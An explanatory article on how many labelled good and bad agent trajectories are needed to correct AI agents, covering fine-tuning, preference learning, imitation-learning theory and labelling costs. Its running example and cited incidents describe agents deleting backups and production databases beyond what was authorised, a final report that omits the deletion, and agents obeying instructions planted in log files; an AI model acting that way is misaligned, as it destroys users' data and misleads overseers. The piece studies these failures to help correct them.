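# Training data for correcting AI agents: how many labelled good and bad action sequences are needed, and where they can come from

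## What it means to correct an agent with labelled examples

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, seeing the results and acting again. Agents write code, manage files and administer servers, often with the same permissions as the person who started them. When an agent behaves badly, its developers can restrict those permissions, filter its actions or rewrite its instructions. They can also change the model itself by training it further on records of behaviour labelled as good or bad. Much of the difficulty in doing this is that, while a chatbot's record is a question and an answer, an agent's may run to dozens of actions, only one of which did the damage.

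### A backup deleted at step 12

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free 20 gigabytes on a server whose disk is almost full. The agent lists directories, empties temporary folders and checks the remaining space. At its twelfth action, it deletes the only backup of the customer database, a large archive that nobody has touched for eight months. Over another 28 actions, it compresses logs and uninstalls unused packages, then reports success, having freed the 20 gigabytes.

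The full record of this attempt (instruction, actions, tool results, final state of the machine) is a trajectory. A step is one action together with the result the agent sees, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps, here 40. Let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$ and $s_t$ be everything the agent has in view when it chooses that action. The model is then a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Training changes those probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers $\theta$. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the setting as a partially observable decision process, meaning that the agent acts on what it has read, which may leave out part of the true state of the world. In this attempt, no second backup exists, but that fact is quite possibly missing from $s_{12}$.

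Real cases resemble this one. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent on a routine task erased a rental-software company's database and every backup, causing a 30-hour outage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four agent products to tidy a folder of five files. Three deleted the only copy of the production passwords.

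### Demonstrations

The most direct correction is a demonstration, a trajectory of the desired behaviour for the model to imitate. To make one from the disk-space case, an editor keeps steps 1 to 11 and replaces step 12 with something better, such as checking whether another copy of the archive exists. A person or a model then has to redo the remaining steps on a restored copy of the machine, because the disk now has less free space than it had in the original run.

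Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen examples, uses the demonstration by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{N_\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory from the collection $D$, and $N_\tau$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the agent's own actions. At each step the model computes the probability it assigns to the demonstrated action. If it gives the check at step 12 a probability of 0.05, that step adds about 3.0 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this sum. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, count only the agent's own tokens in the loss, because the agent doesn't need to learn to reproduce its tools' output.

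This example doesn't include the deletion, so the deletion becomes less likely only because something else becomes more likely. Liu and colleagues say that imitation identifies the right action in a situation without showing which competing actions to reject, or why. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that it is hard to outperform the demonstrator by learning from demonstrations, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, an administrator who knows the server thoroughly might delete an archive without checking anything.

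### Judgements on a trajectory or a step

An outcome label is one judgement on a whole trajectory: success or failure, safe or unsafe. The simplest way to use these labels is to filter out the trajectories with bad labels and fine-tune on the rest, which would leave the disk-space trajectory out of training. The label doesn't show where in a 40-step trajectory the fault lies.

It also depends on what the test measures. A test that measures only free space would pass the disk-space trajectory, and the filter would keep it as an example to imitate. *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents that exceed their instructions, criticises standard test suites for crediting out-of-scope side effects as successful completions. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) attached two automatic tests to each of 150 coding tasks, one for completion and one for a particular harm. Four leading agents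 completed 95.1% of the tasks but only 37.0% without the harm, so about three in five of the "successes" were harmful. Chen and colleagues had selected tasks on which weaker agents had already gone wrong, so these figures don't estimate everyday rates, but they do show how badly a completion test can mislabel training data.

Step labels apply to each action separately. In the example, step 12 and the final report, which omits the deletion, get bad labels, but compressing the logs was fine. Step 12 is also the decisive error, the earliest mistake that causes the failure and is never repaired. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of this kind, with human labels on 2,264 steps from 558 trajectories. They count an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing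 to the task. An action can meet all three conditions even if it is clumsy or unsuccessful.

With step labels, developers can leave bad steps out of the fine-tuning loss and keep the good ones, or score each action separately. The labels still don't include a better alternative to the bad step. Selecting steps by their importance to the task also differs from selecting them by harm. *ATLaS* (2025), a method that trains only on critical steps, defines these as actions that make success much more likely when the agent performs them correctly. Deleting the archive would count as a critical step if success were judged only by free space.

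### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two trajectories, or two actions, for the same situation, with one labelled as better. For example, the disk-space trajectory can be paired with its corrected version, which is labelled as better. Unlike a demonstration, the pair includes an explicit wrong answer, but it does not indicate why that answer is worse or by how much.

One use of pairs is to train a reward model, a model that scores behaviour. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

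$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores $r$ give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-))$ over the collected pairs, which pushes the two scores apart. Only differences matter, so the scores have no natural zero or scale. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained such a model for an agent in a console game that had to reach one particular launch pad out of three. After about 100 comparisons, the model agreed with the true preference more than 90% of the time on new trajectories. That is very few comparisons, but a program could check the criterion, and a program supplied the labels.

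Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with the reward model. Its starting point, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is the aim of earning a high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before training. For an instruction $q$ that problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid q)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

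The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back, and $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the $Z(q)$ terms cancel, because both trajectories answer the same instruction. What remains is a loss on the model itself:

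$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H^+} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{H^-} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)}\right)\right]$$

The derivation comes from chatbots, and extending it to many steps takes some care. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) points out that $Z$ depends on the current state, so it no longer cancels if one applies the argument step by step. The states differ after step 12, for example, when one machine has a backup and the other has none. Summing over whole trajectories avoids this problem by treating each trajectory as a single choice. This is an idealisation, because the agent controls its actions but not the replies of its tools.

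If the two trajectories share their first eleven steps exactly, those steps add identical terms to both sums and cancel out. From step 12 on, the loss pushes down every action in the bad trajectory equally, including the harmless log compression as well as the deletion. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, call this the main weakness of the trajectory-level loss, and instead match similar moments in the two trajectories and compare those. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) uses a simpler method, which cuts each pair at the point where the failed attempt diverges from the successful one. The method discards a failure if the agent has no success on the same task, so tasks the agent always fails yield no pairs.

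The form of the loss causes two more problems. First, *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO works less well on pairs that differ much in length and structure, and careful behaviour often differs from careless behaviour in this way because it includes extra checks and questions to the user. Second, the loss depends only on the gap between the sums, so training can make both trajectories less likely as long as the bad one's probability falls faster. Tajwar and colleagues guard against this by adding the supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss with equal weight.

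### Critiques with a repaired continuation

A written critique gives the missing reason. In the disk-space case, the reason might be that the archive was the only backup and that a request for space did not give the agent permission to destroy data. A repaired continuation then shows the agent stopping further deletions, looking for a way to recover the file and telling the developer what happened. Unlike the corrected demonstration, it keeps the mistake in the record, so it gives the model an example of recovery. Some mistakes can't be undone, and the best continuation is then an honest report of what happened.

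Developers usually train on such texts with supervised fine-tuning, and they have to leave the bad step out of the loss, or the model will learn to take that step and then acknowledge the mistake. Liu and colleagues object more broadly that the model merely learns to recite a fixed explanation. They instead showed the model the expert's action and an alternative in random order, and rewarded it for picking the expert's. On every benchmark they tried, this training followed by ordinary imitation beat three methods based on written reflection or revision. The benchmarks were text-based household, shopping and science tasks, where a wrong action lowers the score but destroys nothing.

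### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning does not need written examples of good behaviour. The agent attempts the task, and a test, a person or a reward model scores the finished trajectory. The update raises the probability of the actions the agent took if the score was high, and raises it less or lowers it if the score was poor. Over many attempts, actions that tend to occur in good trajectories become more likely. Jelley and colleagues used a simple version of this method, with 9,600 attempts at their ten-second game task and one update for every 16 attempts.

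More elaborate versions differ in what they compare the score with. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is going. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average, so if every attempt deletes the backup and gets the same score, the update is zero. When the score comes only at the end, as Truong and colleagues note, every decision in an attempt gets the same score, even though some mattered much more than others. Averaging over many attempts can reduce this problem, which is one reason reinforcement learning uses so many.

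### Whose trajectories?

On-policy data are trajectories produced by the model being trained, while off-policy data come from people or other models. Suppose an experienced administrator records fifty exemplary clean-ups. The administrator always checks the backup schedule first, and so never faces the situation the agent faced at step 12, when it still had gigabytes to find and could see an old archive. Fine-tuning on these recordings teaches the model how to act in the situations the administrator encountered. When the agent reaches a situation that no recording covers, its next choice is less reliable, and this is more likely to happen in longer tasks.

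An example drawn from the agent's own attempts covers a situation the agent reaches and penalizes a mistake it was inclined to make. That is why Liu and colleagues took the wrong alternatives in their pairs from the model they were about to train. The match need not be perfect, since their pairs from a model with 8 billion parameters also helped one half that size. Jelley and colleagues found that first training their agent to imitate a huge amount of human play made it better at recovering when it drifted from a small set of 300 chosen demonstrations. Still, small mismatches may matter. An early version of the divergence-point work built its pairs with a shorter system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) than the agent used, and its results got worse at the same time.

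On-policy data become less representative of the agent's behaviour as the model changes, and they contain few examples of mistakes the agent rarely makes.

### Three kinds of fault

The deletion at step 12 could have come about in different ways, and they call for different examples.

A bad action could come from incompetence, as when an agent means to remove a cache but gets the path wrong. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes what looks like such a case, in which an agent asked to clear one project's cache erased an entire drive. Demonstrations of the correct command and general progress in capability both help with this kind of error.

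The behaviour to correct could be harmful compliance. For example, an intruder with a stolen login asks the agent to destroy the backups, or someone plants that instruction in a log file, and the agent complies. A labeller can often judge such a case from the request, because the request itself is bad. The good example is one in which the agent refuses.

An agent given a legitimate request may also knowingly choose a harmful way to carry it out. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate this from plain error by looking for deliberate steps towards the harmful result in the agent's written reasoning. They concede that this reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced the action. The same delete command can therefore be classed as incompetence or as harmful choice depending on a few sentences that may not reflect why the agent issued it.

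A "bad" label is hardest to define for harmful choices because nothing in the command itself makes the choice bad. Deleting an eight-month-old archive is right if a second copy exists or if the developer has said that old archives can go. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action as one that changes the system or reads sensitive data and is outside the set that the prompt authorises, "explicitly or implicitly". The difficulty is deciding what a prompt implicitly authorises. Jones and colleagues argue that no user could list every constraint in advance, and that doing so would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language. Stating the limits also changes how agents behave. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what the user had consented to from otherwise identical tasks, the rate of overeager actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to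 17.1%. Training examples that spell out every boundary may therefore miss the situations in which agents go wrong.

Human judges face this ambiguity too. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It reached 0.84 for the step labels of Ning and colleagues, but in more than half of their misaligned steps the agent obeyed planted instructions, and many of the others were detours that the researchers had inserted. When Chen and colleagues asked three people whether a task was realistic, whether its harm lay outside what the user would expect and whether the test for it worked, kappa was 0.537. An automatic score can also be wrong, with no disagreement between judges to reveal the error. Truong and colleagues build pairs using a score that rewards a correct final answer and subtracts a little for each extra step and tool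 call, which suits the reasoning problems they study. On the disk-space task, with free space as the test of correctness, the same score would rank an agent that deletes the backup and stops above one that takes more steps to search through caches.

The remaining questions are how many labelled trajectories it takes to correct a fault of this last sort, which of these forms they should take, and who or what can supply them. If an agent destroys something valuable in one clean-up out of a thousand, a developer who waits for it to happen must pay a careful reader to go through some 40,000 steps to find a single bad example. Developers could instead stage the situation in a simulated environment, have other models write or grade the trajectories, or search records of real use, which might already contain examples. Theory and experiment are needed to determine whether one such example is as useful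 as a thousand ordinary ones, or whether the model needs hundreds like it before it stops deleting other people's backups.

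## What theory says about the number of examples

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, it does so in about 90% of attempts. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that any mistake makes the attempt fail. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, but a mistake can also put an agent in an unfamiliar situation where further mistakes are more likely. Theorists of imitation learning, many of them with robots and video games in mind, have worked out how much this second effect can worsen performance and how many trajectories are needed to limit it.

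### Why imitation errors compound

Theorists call training on demonstrations behaviour cloning. Suppose that, in the situations the demonstrator reaches, the trained agent picks a different action on an average fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, and that a bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the agent's extra loss relative to the demonstrator over $H$ steps can grow with the square of $H$. If a mistake affected only its own step, the extra loss would be at most $H\varepsilon$.

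To see why, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the agent's error rate at step $t$ in the demonstrator's situations. Until its first mistake, the agent sees only what the demonstrator would have seen, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the agent may be somewhere no demonstration covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $H-t+1$ in all. Adding up the possibilities gives the loss $L$:

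$$L \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound on the loss is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, out of a possible 100. Without compounding it would be 0.1. An agent can reach the bound if it errs at step 1 in 10% of attempts, makes no other errors in situations the demonstrator encounters, and stays lost for all 100 steps after a mistake. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it loses 10 on average. If the errors were spread evenly over the steps, the average loss would be about 5, still assuming it never recovers.

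### Labelling the situations the agent reaches

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The agent first trains on demonstrations as usual. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The agent retrains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In the disk-space example, the administrator now has to label the action to take in the agent's situation at step 12.

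The benefit depends on how recoverable mistakes are. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine an attempt that the expert controls throughout, and hand the steps over to the agent one at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step, so $H$ handovers add at most

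$$L \le u H \varepsilon$$

With the same 0.1% and 100 steps, this is $0.1u$. If the expert can undo any mistake with a loss of 3, the agent loses at most 0.3, compared with 10 under the earlier bound. If a mistake ruins all 100 steps, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10 again. Listing the wrong directory gives a small $u$, but deleting the only backup gives a large one, because even an expert can recover little in the remaining steps. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible harm, which is usually what the developer most wants to prevent.

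The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\varepsilon$ now refers to the agent's own, messier situations, where 0.1% may be harder to reach. DAgger also needs a lot of work from the expert. When each round contains only a few trajectories, the guarantee of Ross and colleagues needs a number of rounds that grows as $u^2H^2$, though they expect a finer analysis could bring this nearer to $H$. They found that DAgger beat earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. In the Mario experiment the expert was a planning program, so labelling didn't require paid human time.

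### When the quadratic penalty disappears

For years these results seemed to show that imitation from fixed recordings was inherently wasteful for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that much of the waste lay in the analysis. They studied the logarithmic loss, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss from the previous section without the division by length. Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, meaning all the policies that training could produce, let $R$ be the largest total reward an attempt can earn, and let $n$ be the number of demonstrations. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$:

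$$L \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear because Foster and colleagues estimate the probability that the agent departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the attempt. The older analysis starts from the average error per step and multiplies it by $H$ to get a result for whole attempts. Foster and colleagues need no such conversion, because agent and demonstrator are in the same situations until the first departure, so the probability of a departure is the same whichever of them is in control. Minimising the logarithmic loss keeps this probability small by selecting the policy that makes the whole recorded trajectories most probable.

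Ross and Bagnell's inequality still holds. An agent that errs on the first step in 10% of attempts and never recovers still loses 10. But the older analysis overestimated, by a factor of $H$, how many demonstrations it takes to rule out such an agent.

The bounds depend on how reward adds up, whether the policy shares its parameters across steps, and whether the demonstrator is consistent. In the table, $K$ is $\log|\Pi|$, a measure of how much there is to learn, and $K_1$ is the same quantity for the most complex single step. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors.

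| Largest total reward | Consistent demonstrator, shared parameters | Consistent demonstrator, separate parameters per step | Variable demonstrator, shared parameters, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, whatever the length | $RK/n$ | $HRK_1/n$ | $R\sqrt{K/n}$ |
| Up to 1 per step, so $R=H$ | $HK/n$ | $H^2K_1/n$ | $H\sqrt{K/n}$ |

For a fixed loss, the number of demonstrations in the bottom row grows as $H$, $H^2$ and $H^2$, from left to right. Language agents meet the condition on parameters, since a language model uses the same weights at every step. But $K$ may not stay constant, because longer tasks may require more complicated behaviour. When Foster and colleagues trained small language models to close sequences of brackets in the right order, the loss rose with the length of the sequence. The loss did not rise between 50 and 500 steps in a simulated walking task and an Atari game,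 where longer runs repeat the same kind of behaviour.

The bound on total reward, $R$, depends partly on how the developer scores outcomes. With a pass-or-fail score, $R$ is 1 however long the action sequence is. But if the developer counts one destroyed database as being as bad as 1,000 failed clean-ups, $R$ is 1,000, and under the theorem the developer needs 1,000 times as many demonstrations for the same tolerated loss.

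It is doubtful that the demonstrator is consistent, since two administrators would free disk space differently, and so would the same model sampled twice. When the demonstrator varies and the agent earns reward at every step, the quadratic growth returns in the worst case. Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this, even one that can question the expert during training. Growth becomes linear again if no single action changes the eventual result by much, but deleting a backup violates that condition too.

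The most doubtful assumption is that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator. It held by construction in the experiments, where the imitator and expert had the same network architecture. But if an administrator leaves an archive alone because of a conversation with a colleague last week, the agent's context lacks that information, and no setting of the model's weights reproduces the decision reliably. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when the class lacks the true policy, logarithmic-loss training can again give results that worsen with the horizon. How much they worsen depends on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues obtain a bound that doesn't depend on $H$ for an imperfect class, but only if some policy in it is close to the demonstrator under a strict measure of distance between whole trajectories.

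These careful proofs, which have matching lower bounds, undermine the claim that long tasks always require quadratically more demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that DAgger-style labelling is unnecessary. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger solves it after a small, fixed number of attempts, while imitation from fixed recordings needs more demonstrations as the first action becomes more complex. They also expect interaction with the expert to help in practice, for reasons that existing theory captures poorly.

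### Can one label per trajectory replace a label per step?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the advantage of step labels over outcome labels is at most polynomial in the horizon $H$, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of $H$. One would expect a larger advantage, because only step labels show where the fault lies.

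Their method takes a fixed collection of $n$ trajectories, each with only a total score between 0 and 1. It fits a reward model that assigns a score to every step, chosen so that the step scores add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. A developer can then use the fitted step scores as if someone had written them. The risk is that the model fits the old trajectories well and misjudges a new policy $\pi$ that behaves differently. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average score, $\hat J(\pi)$ the estimate from the fitted model and $M$ the number of candidate reward models, then, up to a constant factor and with probability at least $1-\delta$:

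$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ compares the new policy with the one that produced the data. Each action in each situation has a ratio, which is how often the new policy reaches that situation and takes that action divided by how often the old policy does. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If the improved agent checks for a second copy of the archive in half its attempts and the old one did so in 1%, that action has a ratio of 50. If the old agent never checked, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

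To keep the error below $\Delta$, one solves for $n$:

$$n \approx \frac{H^3\,C\,\log(M/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

The theorem still allows the amount of data needed to grow as the cube of the horizon, so going from 10 steps to 100 could multiply the number of trajectories by 1,000. "No more difficult up to polynomial factors" can therefore still mean much more labelling, although cubic growth is an upper limit and real needs may grow more slowly.

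The method's success is surprising because a fitted model could overrate step 12, underrate step 30 by the same amount and still match every total. The proof rules this out using situations that agents reach by many routes. If different beginnings lead to the same situation and different endings follow it, errors that cancel in one combination of beginning and ending will not cancel in another.

This argument fits language agents badly because their situation at any step includes the whole transcript so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models that generate text token by token, $C$ essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 40 actions, that ratio is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

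Old records can cover a narrow correction much more easily. Suppose the new policy raises the probability of checking at step 12 from 5% to 90% and otherwise acts as before. A trajectory that includes that check is then only 18 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, however many other steps it has. Coverage is therefore a bigger problem when old records are used to teach an agent a whole new way of working than when they are used to change one decision it already sometimes gets right.

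If developers can restore a machine to an intermediate state, they can also compute step scores directly from outcomes. They run the agent many times from step 12 onwards, with and without deleting the backup, and compare the average results. An action's advantage is its average result minus the average over all the actions the policy might take at that point. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy are valid step rewards, whereas rewarding each action by its average result alone can teach the wrong behaviour. However, the final score must reflect the loss of the backup, or the deletion will appear harmless.

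### Why other results favour step labels

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact estimate of how many trajectories are needed to learn from outcome labels. In its setting, each step can earn up to 1, so the total over $H$ steps can reach $H$. For a fixed error in that total, the number of trajectories needed grows as $H^4$, with upper and lower bounds that match apart from logarithmic factors. The paper compares this with a known lower bound of $H^3$ for step labels. These exponents are not comparable with the cube in the theorem of Jia and colleagues, where the total never exceeds 1. If the developer instead tolerates an error that is a fixed percentage of the maximum total, both counts shrink by a factor of $H^2$, to $H^2$ for outcome labels and $H$ for step labels.

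Either way, labelling only whole trajectories takes $H$ times as many trajectories as labelling each step, or 100 times as many at 100 steps. But each step-labelled trajectory then needs 100 judgements, so the total number of judgements is about the same. On this result, step labels mainly reduce the number of trajectories to run. Whether they also save money depends on whether judging a single step costs more than judging a whole trajectory.

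Everything so far assumes that a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. Ren and Xie also consider a score that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, learning from outcomes can require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. This is like a combination lock with two settings per dial. Someone who tries random combinations and is told only whether the lock opened learns nothing from almost every try, while someone who is told which dials were right knows the whole combination after one try. For 40 steps, their bound requires about 275 billion outcome-labelled trajectories.

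A safe-or-unsafe label follows this all-or-nothing rule, because one harmful step makes the trajectory unsafe. But the exponential figure applies when successes are extremely rare in the data, and agents perform much better than random. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of 100-step attempts, which gives the learner plenty of successes to compare with failures. The agent's performance before correction therefore determines whether learning from outcome labels is infeasible or only requires many labels.

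The number of attempts needed also depends on how reward varies with the situation. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that gather new data as they learn. With outcome rewards alone, their algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows with the horizon $H$ as $H^3$, within about a factor of $H$ of what a comparable method needs with step rewards. But they also construct two-step tasks in which reward depends on $d$ features. Step rewards make these tasks learnable in about $d^2$ attempts, while outcome rewards require a number exponential in $d$, even though the tasks are short. They also warn that an algorithm that first fits a reward model and then explores with that model fixed can get stuck and never collect the data that would correct it.

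Two other papers from 2026 make broader claims on weaker grounds. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models later steps as noise, so the evidence about a step fades exponentially with its distance from the end. In one example, 90% of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step survives each later step, and a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end. At 70%, the limit is about 32. Emadi says the model falls outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues because its coverage deteriorates exponentially with length. The main bound covers tests that use only final results, although a real learner also sees the actions. The single-author manuscript still has question marks where some citations should be. The model also fits decisive errors poorly, because by definition nothing later repairs them. A backup deleted at step 13 is still missing at step 40,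 so the evidence fades only if the final check doesn't cover the backup.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) studies how many examples are needed to train a checker of reasoning chains, which is a different task from training an agent. Guo claims that if different reasoners can reach the same answers by different routes, step labels reduce this number by a factor of about $H/\ln H$, or 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Such a factor would be compatible with Jia and colleagues, since it grows more slowly than $H$. However, it does not follow from the two error bounds as stated. For 10,000 examples of 20 steps, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 1.5. Guo also acknowledges that the underlying bounds are vacuous at practical training sizes. The thesis's measured advantage of 4.8 on a mathematics benchmark is better evidence than the theorem.

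*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more useful result for choosing labels. It studies models that read a solution, write down their thoughts and predict the outcome, and shows that rewarding only the prediction can force the written thoughts to contain information about individual steps. This happens when the predictions are accurate, the outcome is hard to guess without checking, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. A test of free disk space fails the last condition for the deletion at step 12, because the score is the same whether or not a second copy of the archive exists. No number of these outcome labels would teach a model to check for the second copy.

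### The arithmetic of rare failures

The theorems bound average loss, and an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves perfectly except in one attempt in 10,000, when it destroys something valuable, has an almost spotless average. Let $p$ be the probability of the fault in one attempt. Collecting $k$ natural examples takes about $k/p$ attempts, so 1,000 examples of a fault with $p = 1/10{,}000$ take

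$$\frac{1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = 10{,}000{,}000$$

attempts, or 400 million steps at 40 steps each.

Showing that the fault is rare takes fewer attempts, but still many. The probability of seeing no failure in $m$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs this probability to be at most 5% when the rate is exactly one in 10,000:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

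All 30,000 attempts must finish without a failure. If one fails, the developer needs about 47,000 attempts in total, with no second failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a correction halved the failure rate, at the conventional 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly 470,000 attempts before the correction and as many after it. These figures assume that the test tasks resemble real use and that the tester recognises every failure.

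Staging the dangerous situation changes the first calculation. If the agent deletes the backup in one out of ten attempts on a simulated server with one old archive and too little space, 10,000 attempts yield the 1,000 examples. Staging also lowers the coverage coefficient. The old policy may have taken an action only once in 10,000 attempts that the new policy should take routinely in that situation, but a counterpart of that action may be common in the staged data. The staged failure rate doesn't measure how often such situations arise naturally, so a claim about everyday use still requires the 30,000 clean attempts.

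### Correct labels and prior knowledge

All of these theorems assume that labels are correct, or at least correct on average. Random errors then increase the number of examples needed but don't change what the agent eventually learns. But a test that measures only free disk space will label deleting the archive as good every time, so more data makes the agent learn to delete it more reliably. When human judges disagree about what an agent was allowed to do, it is unclear what the correct label would be.

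The theorems also account for little of what a pretrained model already knows. The quantity $\log|\Pi|$ covers everything training might have to distinguish. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has at most $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion. With $R = 1$ and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the first bound of Foster and colleagues then gives about seven trillion demonstrations. Yet the launch-pad reward model described earlier learned its criterion from about 100 comparisons.

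Now suppose that pretraining has already taught the model what backups are and why people keep them, and that fine-tuning only has to settle whether or not it checks before deleting. Then $|\Pi|$ is 2, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the same formula gives about 350 demonstrations. Real fine-tuning lies somewhere between these extremes. Where it lies depends on how a particular model generalises from a small dataset, which only experiments can measure.

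## What it costs people to label long action sequences

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot and asked which was better. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare complete trajectories, which Christiano and colleagues estimated would take about ten times as much human time per data point.

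Their contractors needed three to five seconds for the average question. With 700 answers, the simulated robots did almost as well as robots trained on the true score. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 of their own answers, in less than an hour. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, while clips shorter than a second or two took people about as long to judge as clips of that length. The clip length that made the best use of people's time was therefore about the shortest at which they could still see what was going on.

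Labellers often need to see an AI agent's whole trajectory to judge its actions. A backflip fits into two seconds of video, but a reader can't judge step 12 of the disk-space example without knowing what the developer asked for and whether the agent had looked for another copy. Labellers have therefore gone back to reading complete records, and several groups have published how long this takes and how often the readers agree.

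### Hours per trajectory

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed attempts by AI agents, most of them working in teams. Three experts divided the logs equally and labelled each with the agent responsible for the failure, the step that was the decisive error, and the reason. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, which they discussed together before checking one another's work. The labelling took 84.3 hours of human time in all, or about 27.5 minutes per log.

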